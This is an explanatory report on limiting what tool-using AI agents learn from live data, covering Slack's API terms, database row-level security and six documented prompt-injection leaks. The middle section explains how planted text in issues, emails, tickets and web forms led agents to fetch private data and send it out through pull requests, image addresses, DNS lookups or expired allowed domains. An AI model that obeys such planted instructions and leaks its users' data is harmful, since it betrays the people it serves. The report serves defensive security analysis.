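# Query-level access control for tool-using AI agents: what can limit what an agent learns from live data

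## What does it mean to control an agent's access query by query?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action, see the result and decide what to do next. Companies increasingly let agents read private data such as staff messages, customer records and payroll. Dataset-level access gives the agent a whole collection, either as a copy or through a single grant to read everything in it. Query-level access leaves the data in the system that holds it, and software checks each request separately. Databases and operating systems have checked individual requests for decades, but most of those requests came from programs that were written in advance and could be inspected. An agent composes its requests as it works, based on a task in plain language and whatever it has read so far, and it can pass on what it learns by email, in a chat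 or in a file. The practical question is how much per-request checks limit what the agent learns and what it passes on.

### How an agent reads data

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on computer systems for people by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is any function that ordinary software can run, such as querying a database, searching the web or sending an email. The model only writes a request, called a tool call. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model at that moment. The model then uses the longer context to write either another tool call or an answer. Many products connect models to tools and data sources through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

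Suppose a company keeps its payroll in a live database table, where each row holds one employee's name, team, job title, salary, overtime and bank account. The company gives its managers an assistant that can query this table, read the manager's mailbox and send email. One manager has eight people under her and is allowed to see their pay but nobody else's. She asks how much overtime added to her team's wage bill last month. The model queries the team's overtime, and the database returns eight rows, each with a name and an amount. The model adds up the amounts and replies with only the total, but all eight names and amounts stay in its context while she asks her next question or has the assistant open her mail.

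Agents normally read more than they report. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that a more autonomous agent builds its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more than it returns, without anyone inspecting the steps. They argue that a company could enforce a chatbot's privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer. An agent has no single place where this would work, because private data also sits in the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools and the notes it saves for later.

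### Copies and live queries

The payroll assistant could search a copy of the table, which the company would export to a search index every night. Or it could query the table itself each time a manager asks something.

Microsoft sells both arrangements for its Copilot assistant and compares them in its *Connectors overview*. A "synced" connector, which an administrator sets up for the whole organisation, copies content from an outside system into Microsoft's index. A "federated" connector leaves the content at its source and fetches it over MCP when someone asks a question. Each user must first sign in with their own account. Microsoft recommends federated connectors for data that is sensitive or changes quickly. Bhatia (2026) announced their general release in May 2026 in *Federated Copilot connectors*, with links to services including Notion, HubSpot and the credit-rating firm Moody's.

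Copied data can carry permissions with it. Microsoft's index stores a list of permitted readers with each item and filters search results against it. But that list is also a copy, and the connector refreshes it only periodically. If the payroll manager moves to another department at noon, an index may keep showing her the old team's pay until the next refresh, whereas a live query is checked against the source's current permissions. Slack, the workplace messaging service, chose live queries for this reason when it extended its search to Google Drive and GitHub. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that because Slack's databases hold no outside data, neither the content nor the permissions can go stale there.

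Revocation is also simpler. Once an administrator withdraws the grant, the next request fails, whereas withdrawing a copy means finding and deleting it, often on somebody else's servers. A break-in also exposes less, because a thief who gets into the assistant's servers finds the rows behind recent questions, not the whole payroll. And the source can log the account, rows and time of every request. When data is exported, the source can log only the export itself, not what the recipient later does with the file.

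These checks work only if the source receives the identity of the user the agent is acting for. If the payroll assistant queries the table through its own account, and that account can read every row, the check will pass no matter who is asking. A similar problem may explain a complaint on Google's developer forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*. The poster had set up a test user without permission to open a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but that user could get the table's full content by asking the Gemini Enterprise assistant. The poster then learned that the table needed an extra column of access information. This is one person's report and weak evidence about the product, but the mistake it describes is easy to make.

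The check also has to run in ordinary software rather than in the model. A company could instruct the model to refuse questions about other teams' pay, and the model would usually comply. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is a poor basis for security, because if a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

### Slack's change of terms

In 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, pushed outside developers to query its data live instead of copying it. On 29 May, Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced new terms for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software reads Slack messages. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarised the terms as a ban on bulk export, on persistent copies, archives and indexes, and on using the data in large language models. Slack instead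 offered a Real-time Search API, which lets an app search messages and files where they are stored and retrieve the matches.

Slack introduced new rate limits with the terms. Apps that vendors distribute commercially outside Slack's Marketplace, where Slack reviews apps before listing them, could now make only one request a minute for channel history or for the replies in a thread, and get at most 15 messages each time. That allows up to 21,600 messages a day through either type of request. Existing installations of these apps kept their old limits. A customer's own internal apps can still make 50 or more requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, which allows at least 50,000 messages a minute.

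Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) gives the fullest account of the reasons. It argues that bulk downloads risk exposing sensitive information and undermine Slack's access controls, "such as private channel membership". The argument is sound but incomplete. Slack shows a private channel only to its members. Once a vendor has the messages in its own index, Slack can no longer enforce that rule, and the channel stays private only if the vendor reproduces the membership list correctly and keeps it up to date.

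Glean, which sells AI search across a firm's applications, had been indexing its customers' Slack messages. It told them the change would hamper their ability to use their own data with the AI platform of their choice, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. According to the National Law Review, Glean also wrote that access "on a query-by-query basis" locks the data within Slack and limits results to what Slack's search can find. The same article reports a widespread suspicion in the industry that Salesforce wanted the conversations for its own AI products. That may well be true, but the security argument does not depend on whether it is. The article also warns customers who built internal models on Slack archives that they must redesign them, which seems to conflict with Slack's statement that customers' internal apps face no restrictions on access.

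Glean had a point about the quality of search without an index. Glean sells indexing, so it has an interest in saying this, and its *So, your AI vendor is building enterprise connectors* makes the sales case that most of its customers draw on at least three sources to answer one question. But Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, which covers search both with and without an index, also warns that quality may be lower without one.

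The live interface has since become the normal route. In October 2025, Slack opened it to a limited group and added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage to its terms. Slack (2026) announced general availability, along with an MCP server, on 17 February 2026 and reported more than 50 partners, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Search queries and tool calls had each grown 25-fold since October. According to its developer changelog (Slack, 2026), Slack replaced a single broad search permission with separate ones for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages. An app must have the permission for public channels. The others require consent from both the user and an administrator, and the user can withdraw their consent.

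Glean also moved to live search. According to its *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, it stopped using Slack's Discovery API, an older interface that Slack reserves for security and compliance work, on 3 March 2026, and every Glean customer who connects Slack must now use live search. Customers with a written exception from Slack can still have a full index. With live search, message bodies pass through memory and never enter Glean's index, though Glean still collects the lists of users, channels and memberships. The change ended customers' daily digests. Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices* tells administrators to expect slow, partial or timed-out answers to broad analytical questions, and advises users to break these into smaller ones. Google Cloud says its own live Slack connector is also rate-limited, to roughly ten requests a minute.

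The same division would apply to the payroll table. A live query suits a manager's question about eight people. But an analyst who wants to know how pay has changed across the whole firm over five years needs most of the table, so under query-level access the analyst either can't answer the question or gets something close to a full copy.

### The answer is also a copy

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* recommends giving search results to a language model as context, but it also forbids developers to store or copy any data they retrieve. Read literally, these instructions conflict, because text in a model's context is a copy. Slack evidently means lasting storage, and a copy that disappears when the task ends is much less dangerous than an archive. But while the task runs, the copy is outside Slack's control, in a program that can write messages. The copy can also grow. The documentation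 describes an app that searches, finds a promising thread and then retrieves the whole thread, or the last 50 messages of a project channel.

In the example of the manager and her overtime total, the database checked one query, found that she was entitled to the eight rows and released them. If she now asks the assistant to answer an email from a supplier, that check does not control whether any of those amounts end up in the reply. Even if the company withdraws her access at noon, the rows she fetched at eleven remain in the assistant's context until someone discards that context.

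Access control decides whether a requester may read a piece of data, and information-flow control decides where the data may go afterwards. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the first as a gate at the source and the second as following the data through tool calls and memory. They treat access control as primary because it limits exposure before any leak can happen. That seems right, since an agent cannot leak a salary it never read, but access control does not limit where the agent sends the salaries it is allowed to read. Christodorescu and colleagues list secure information flow as a separate principle from least privilege (a program should hold no more rights than its task needs) and complete mediation (every access should pass a check). They examined 11 attacks on real agent systems and found a breach of secure information flow in most of them and a breach of least privilege in fewer than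 half. They picked the cases as illustrations, so the proportions are only suggestive.

One rule in Slack's search interface joins the two kinds of control by limiting what a query may fetch according to where the answer will appear. When someone calls an app from a public channel, the search returns only public messages, even if that person has allowed the app to read their private channels. In a channel shared with another company, it returns only messages from that channel. When an agent searches from a service outside Slack, Slack has no information about where the answer will appear. It then relies on a guideline against exposing messages to people who could not see them in Slack, which a developer can break without any software detecting it.

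### Whom the controls are meant to stop

Slack aimed its terms mainly at vendors whose apps were accumulating copies of other people's conversations. Live queries reduce that risk considerably, because a vendor that never holds the archive cannot lose it. In a working assistant, the risk comes from something other than stored copies.

A user may ask for data they aren't allowed to see. The payroll manager, for example, might request the salaries of a neighbouring team or of her own director. Access control exists for this case, and a check at the database table will stop her as long as the query carries her identity rather than the assistant's.

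The agent may simply make a mistake. Suppose the manager wants a short note to her team about overtime, and the assistant includes a breakdown by name. She was entitled to see every figure, and the query was sensible, but everyone on the team can now see what the others earned. Lahjouji and Colaco cite benchmarks in which agents frequently shared data that was accurate and available but inappropriate to the situation. An access check can't catch this mistake because it has no information about who will receive the note.

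An outsider may also plant text where the agent will read it. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys this text as if it were an instruction from its user. The usual aim is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who has no right to it. The outsider doesn't need an account at the company. An email to the manager may be enough, because the assistant reads her email in the same context where it handles her team's pay.

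How much an outsider can reach this way depends on the agent's rights, which are usually broader than the task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a single issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody can write a rule that allows only this until the user has stated the task, and a follow-up request changes the rule. A simpler system checks each query against the user's standing permissions, so an assistant that the manager has asked only to sort her mail can still read eight salaries. If a planted instruction made it fetch them, the database would log a legitimate request from her account, and the leak would be limited to those eight people only because she has no right to read about anyone else.

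## How have agents been made to leak live data?

Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can make an AI assistant leak its user's private data, sometimes just by sending an email or filling in a web form. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, involving GitHub, Supabase, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce, the assistant fetched the leaked data while it worked and held no bulk copy. It used an account that was allowed to read the data, so a permission check at the source would have let the request through. The cases differ in how much data the account could reach and how the data got out.

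### Why models obey planted text

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and an email the agent has opened all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. Checking the format of incoming text doesn't solve the problem either, because natural language has no fixed structure to check against (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

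*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker can type to the agent or alter what the user types, from indirect injection, in which the attacker can only plant text for the agent to read. The survey considers the indirect attacker the most constrained in its scheme and also highly realistic. All six cases involve indirect injection.

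The weakness is hard to train away because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A manager might ask her assistant to follow the steps in an attached checklist, for example. The assistant has to work out that she wants it to follow the checklist but not the instructions in a supplier's email, even though both are written in ordinary English.

### The lethal trifecta

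Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into stealing private data. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never sees the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data out.

The payroll assistant has all three, since strangers can write to the mailbox it reads. Removing its email tool would not be enough to prevent a leak, because Willison counts any web request, image that loads or link that a user might click as a way for data to leave. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server at that address can see it when the address is requested. If an assistant's answer includes an image, the program displaying the answer may request it immediately, without a click.

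Willison listed 17 cases in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This is a sensible emergency repair, but private data and untrusted text remain together in the model's context, so an attacker who finds another route can still extract the data. Users who combine tools from several suppliers over MCP may not get even this protection, since no single vendor controls the whole setup.

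### GitHub and the user's own account

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security firm Invariant Labs, describes an attack on agents that connect to GitHub through its official MCP server. The firm set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, and planted text in an issue in the public one. A user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

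The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "always allow" and stop watching.

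The attack needed no bug in the server. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's own account. GitHub's permission check therefore worked correctly on every request but did not stop the leak.

A narrower query permission would have stopped this attack, since the task needed only the public repository. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked the first request for private data. The firm has a commercial interest in such rules because it sells software that enforces them. Its rule would block legitimate tasks that need two repositories. A rule on where data may go would also have stopped the attack, and Microsoft and GitHub have since built experimental support for one, using security labels.

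Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the fault lay in how the agent combined permitted actions. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Scanning can catch credentials because they often have a recognisable form, but it would probably have missed the salary and the move to South America.

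### Supabase and the exempt account

Supabase provides hosted databases built on Postgres, an open-source database system. Its customers can use row-level security, which silently limits each query to the rows the requester may see. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis published a case involving an account that was exempt from those limits.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises an attack scenario. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reaches the database through a "service role" that bypasses all row-level security. One ticket, written by an attacker posing as a customer, contains planted instructions. The assistant follows them, reading a private table of integration tokens (credentials that connect one service to another) and writing the tokens into the ticket's message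 thread, where the attacker reads them. The data leaves through an ordinary database write, so a filter on email or web traffic would not have caught it.

This was a demonstration, and *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (Supabase, 2025) states that no customer has reported a leak through MCP. It also disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains "fully enforced", but concedes that the server operated with higher privilege in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database enforced its rules, but those rules exempted the account the agent was using, so the token table was as exposed to the agent as it would have been without row-level security.

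A narrower query permission would have helped more clearly here than in the other five cases. An account that could read only support tickets could not have read the tokens, whatever instructions the model followed. Willison points out that read-only mode would also have stopped the attack by blocking the database write. But read-only mode still leaves the private rows in the agent's context, where another tool could send them out. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in that mode.

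Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its September 2025 plans included access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and an MCP server that would reuse a customer's existing row-level policies. Supabase's current setup instructions recommend read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user without write access.

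The company's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a working business. That is good advice for a developer testing an application, but it doesn't help a payroll manager, who can't get a useful answer about last month's overtime from a test database.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the next exit

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail, chats and files they can already open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee an email, an attack they called EchoLeak. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and text planted in the email then shaped its answer. Copilot could not send email in this setting, but its answer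 included an image whose address contained the private data, and the employee's own program sent that data out when it requested the image.

Reddy and Gujral describe three protections that failed: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites, so a request to a permitted address still delivered the data to the attacker.

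Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, it also began stripping some links and images from external content, and reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, nobody is known to have lost data to it, and several of the leaks on Willison's list are older, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a production system.

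A narrower query permission would have helped only a little against EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to the documents and may recently have asked about them. The control that mattered was a rule on where data may go. Microsoft had one, but it checked only the first address the data went to.

In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes. In August, the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in the assistant's lasting memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft also patched CoSnitch on its servers.

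*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three further attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Simonovich and his colleagues at Cato AI Labs found. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email and waits for the user to ask Copilot something. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes by which data left as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

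Stopping ReLeak requires the same control as stopping EchoLeak, but applied to every exit at once, because blocking images alone leaves code and file links open. Narrower permissions would at least have limited the loss, because an assistant summarising one project does not need to search every chat its user has ever joined. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar leak from another agent, Rovo, which works across a company's Atlassian software. Rovo leaked task records and internal documents despite the organisation's controls on web search.

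### Salesforce and the public form

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Agentforce agents can query the customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website where a potential customer, or "lead", can leave contact details and a description of what they need. Salesforce adds the answers directly to the company's records. A stranger therefore needs no account or password to write text into the database that the agent reads.

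Noma Labs used this form in a 2025 demonstration called ForcedLeak. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, gives the vulnerability's severity as 9.4 on the standard ten-point scale in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The researchers first asked the agent a question unrelated to sales, and it answered (Dataconomy, 2025). The planted text took effect when an employee asked the agent to process new leads.

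Salesforce's Agentforce could contact only approved web domains, but one domain on the list had expired. Anyone can normally register an expired domain and receive the data sent to it. Noma reported the flaw, known as ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The head of Aim Labs told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

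A correctly maintained rule on where the agent could send data would have stopped ForcedLeak, and Salesforce's fix added one. But the form still accepted text from strangers, and the agent still read it. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April 2026 the firm Capsule Security found that public forms could again make Agentforce leak company data, and that agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio had the same weakness. Both vendors issued patches.

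Zenity Labs then disclosed SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that started from the same Web-to-Lead form. The planted text directed the agent, which had a tool for querying records, to collect company names and deal sizes. The data left through DNS, the system that translates site names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can pass the requested name to an outside server, so the name can carry information out even if nobody opens a web page. This bypassed Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard. Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce closed the route on 18 August.

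SalesBleed was also a demonstration. A destination rule that covered DNS lookups would have stopped the data from leaving. A narrower query permission would have made the leak much smaller, because an agent processing one new lead needs that lead and perhaps a few related records, not the size of every deal. Zenity pointed out that it could have used its planted text to request anything the query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

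### Demonstrations and real thefts

None of the six cases has a confirmed victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a review from August 2026, also finds no confirmed victim of EchoLeak or of ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against another commercial service. Some sources blur the difference between demonstrations and attacks on real victims. Kim and colleagues list access to private GitHub repositories among "recent incidents", although Invariant Labs used repositories it had set up itself. The OECD's entry on Capsule Security's findings classes them as exploited in practice, but an AI system wrote that text, so it is weak evidence of a theft.

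The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a victim of EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image, and no mention of the attacker's email. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents this way.

In the largest recent theft involving an AI tool, thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two developers' systems. Binance's account, as Constantin reports it, mentions no prompt injection, and the thieves wanted money, not data. An intruder on an employee's computer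 can act under that employee's identity, so a permission check will give him whatever the employee may have. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. In November, a coding assistant exposed live passwords after failing to find a settings file, according to *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Are newer models robust enough?

If models learned to ignore planted text, most of these attacks would fail at the start, and the routes by which data leaves would matter much less. The incidents can't show how close the newest models are to that, because researchers usually publish only the attacks that worked, and they test whole products in which the model is only one part. When a success rate is given, it is for one attack. For example, the *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a reported 100% success rate in repeated tests of ShadowLeak. Invariant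 Labs got past Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new, with injections it called "relatively simplistic", but newer models may well resist the same text.

The incidents show that at least some attacks on deployed products succeeded in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of their targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Microsoft was still closing the ReLeak routes in November.

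Models arguably do not need to resist every attack. Training, warnings and classifiers all make an attack harder, and Supabase found that its measures reduced the risk. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may give up or attract attention. Companies already rely on spam filters that miss some spam, and they could decide to treat prompt injection the same way, particularly for agents that handle nothing very sensitive.

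Willison rejects this for anything worth stealing. Vendors of protective software often advertise that it stops 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. The arithmetic supports him. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

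| Share of attempts the defence stops | Attempts needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who repeats the same text will succeed less often than the rates in the table, and one who learns from each failure will succeed more often. But emails cost almost nothing, and one company may have thousands of employees to target. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a commercial product before approaching a victim.

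Microsoft sells one of the affected assistants, and its *Information-flow control* takes a position close to Willison's. It argues that security "can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations" and that designers should assume that whatever an agent can do when its user asks, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. On this view, a more robust model makes a leak less likely, but the possible damage still depends on what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

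That seems right for payroll or customer records, though the incidents are also a reason not to trust fixed rules too much. Microsoft's list of approved sites and Salesforce's list of approved domains were both ordinary software, and both failed. After such a failure, an engineer can remove an expired domain from the list and check that the agent can no longer send anything to it, but nobody can check a model against every sentence a stranger might write.

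A company that accepts this argument has to restrict the agent after it reads any outside text, even if the text turns out to be harmless. Once the payroll assistant had opened the supplier's email, it would need the manager's approval to both query salaries and send messages. The manager would be interrupted for this approval even when the supplier was honest.

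## Can the database decide, query by query, what an agent may see?

Several of the leaks described above would have been smaller if the agent's account had had access to less data. Database administrators have had tools for this since the 1970s. Administrators can hide columns, disguise values or limit each person to certain rows, and the database applies those limits to every query, whether a programmer or a language model wrote it. This works only if the database can tell which person a query is for, and many agents connect in a way that hides that person's identity.

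### Hiding columns and rows

The payroll manager needs her team's names, salaries and overtime, but not their bank account numbers. The administrator can keep these numbers from her assistant by defining a view, a stored query that people can use as if it were a table. The view leaves out the payroll table's bank account column, and managers can query the view but not the table. A column mask keeps the column but replaces the account numbers with characters such as asterisks for anyone without permission to see them.

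Row-level security can enforce the rule that she may see only her own eight people. The administrator attaches a policy to the table, setting a condition that a row must meet before the requester can see it. PostgreSQL, the open-source database that Supabase hosts, documents this feature in *Row Security Policies*. If an administrator switches row security on without writing a policy, ordinary users get no rows. PostgreSQL checks each row against the policy before applying the conditions in the user's query, because a function in those conditions could otherwise leak data from a hidden row. The only exceptions are functions guaranteed not to leak anything.

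### The added condition

Suppose the payroll table also records each employee's manager, and the manager asks her assistant who earns more than 60,000. The model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT name, salary
FROM payroll
WHERE salary > 60000;
```

The row policy says that a row's manager must match the account running the query, which PostgreSQL calls `current_user`. In effect, the database runs this instead:

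```sql
SELECT name, salary
FROM payroll
WHERE salary > 60000
  AND manager = current_user;
```

If forty people in the company earn more than 60,000 and three of them are on her team, the agent receives three names and three salaries. It isn't told how many rows are missing or that a policy applied. The model can't remove the condition, even if an email has misled it, because the database adds the condition after the model has written the query.

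Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described this technique for INGRES, an early database system they were building at Berkeley. In one example, an employee called Smith may see only his own record. If he asks for Jones's salary, INGRES changes the request to one for a record whose name is both Jones and Smith, and finds nothing. They preferred this to checks deep in the code that fetches stored data because it was simpler, allowed more complicated rules and usually added almost no extra time.

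Oracle later sold the same idea as the Virtual Private Database. The administrator writes a function that returns a condition. Whenever someone queries the protected table, the database calls the function, appends the condition to the query and runs the modified query (Byun, 2004, *Access Control by Query Modification*, seminar slides).

### Trimmed answers and refused queries

Now suppose the manager asks how her team's pay compares with the company average. The agent queries the average salary for the whole table, then for her team. The database adds the same condition to both queries, so both return the same number, and the agent tells her her team earns exactly the company average. No salary has leaked, but the answer is false, and nothing in the results would alert her or the model.

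Stonebraker and Wong knew of this problem. They let the administrator choose between adding the condition inside an average and leaving company-wide averages unrestricted. Under the second option, someone restricted to the toy department who asked for the average salary got the company's true figure. But if he added a condition that every employee met, he got the toy department's figure, although the two questions meant the same thing. They could not exempt all averages from the policy, because the average salary of everyone called Smith may be one person's salary.

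Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, proposed rejecting queries that ask for more than the user may see, instead of silently trimming the results. They called silent trimming the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero takes a staged world for the real one. In Byun's summary, a student who asks for the average grade under this model gets the average of her own grades. Under their alternative, the non-Truman model, the database runs a query exactly as written if a query using only the views the user may read would always give the same result. Otherwise, it rejects the query and tells the user. The student's request for everyone's average would therefore be rejected, though she could still ask for her own.

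Refusal is harder to build than trimming because the database has to work out whether an equivalent, permitted query exists. That can depend on the current data. If the rules allow average grades only for courses with more than ten students, the database has to check enrolment before it can accept the query.

For an agent, a refusal is usually better than a trimmed answer. A model can read an error message, then try a narrower query or tell the manager that she isn't allowed to see the company average. If it gets a wrong number with no warning, it may use that number in every later step. However, refusing makes more queries fail, including some that would have been harmless.

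PostgreSQL does both, silently leaving out rows a user may not see but returning an error if the query asks for a column the user may not read. In an example from its documentation, a user named Alice requests every column of a table and gets an error because she may not read the password column. When she lists only the columns she may read, she gets every row. PostgreSQL also has a setting that returns an error whenever a policy would have removed rows, which is meant for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous.

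### One account for everyone

The condition `manager = current_user` protects the other teams only if the query runs under the manager's name. Many agents instead connect through a service account, a single account that the software uses for all its users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that such an account may have broader rights than the person asking. Their paper, *Data Agents Under Attack*, is a security study of six data-analysis agents, including Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery service.

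In the payroll example, the assistant serves every manager, so its account must be able to read every row that any manager may see, which is probably the whole table. Any row policy on that account will give the payroll manager and the head of sales the same access.

Long before agents, companies used application code to limit what each user could see by adding the right condition to each query. Rizvi and colleagues described this approach as common and full of drawbacks. But programmers wrote the queries in advance, so a colleague could at least check that each one included the condition. An agent writes new queries as it works. If the company relies on the model to add the condition, one omission or one planted instruction that the model follows can expose the whole table.

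Service accounts may also be exempt from row policies. PostgreSQL never applies these policies to superusers or accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and it normally exempts the table's owner too. An assistant that connects through the account that created the payroll table can therefore read every salary, unless the owner has opted to be subject to the table's row policies. The service role in the Supabase demonstration was exempt from row policies.

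### Telling the database who is asking

The most direct remedy is for each user to sign in to the data source personally, as Microsoft requires for its federated Copilot connectors. But many employees have no personal account on the company's database, so the application has to pass their identity another way.

PostgreSQL lets a connection switch roles. In an example from its documentation, the command `SET ROLE alice` makes the database apply Alice's permissions to the commands that follow. The payroll software could switch to the manager's role before her question and switch back afterwards. If she has no role in the database, the software can store her user number in a session variable, a setting that belongs to the current connection, and the row policy can compare that number with the one in each row. Compile N Run's tutorial *PostgreSQL Row Level Security* shows a policy of this kind.

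Both methods fail if the agent can change the identity. Switching roles and setting variables are ordinary SQL commands, so an agent that can send any SQL over the connection could issue them too. The software around the model has to set the identity and then block any such command from the model. Oracle controls this step more tightly. According to Byun, an Oracle "application context" holds facts about the user, such as a customer number, and the administrator links each context to a particular package of stored code that fills it in. The policy then reads the customer number from the context.

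If the database receives the right identity, it limits the agent to what the manager may read. Most of her requests need less access than that, so some designs issue credentials for a single task.

### Asking the model to respect permissions

Some systems describe the user's permissions to the model and ask it to write only permitted queries. Fei and Yang (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, using three existing sets of questions with known correct SQL (Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench). They gave each database plausible roles, such as a sales analyst, and listed the columns and operations each role could use. A language model drafted most of the roles, and four people with database experience reviewed them. This produced 21,502 question-role combinations across 53 databases. For each combination it tried, a model had to write a permitted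 query or refuse.

The benchmark, published in July 2026, counts a violation when a model answers a request it should have refused, or uses something forbidden in answering a permitted one. It counts an over-refusal when the model refuses a permitted request. The researchers also ran a small study of row-level rules, using 298 query-role pairs from five Spider databases. Each table cell gives the violation rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both as percentages of all requests.

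| Model (release year) | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench | Row-level study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 | 2.2 / 9.2 |
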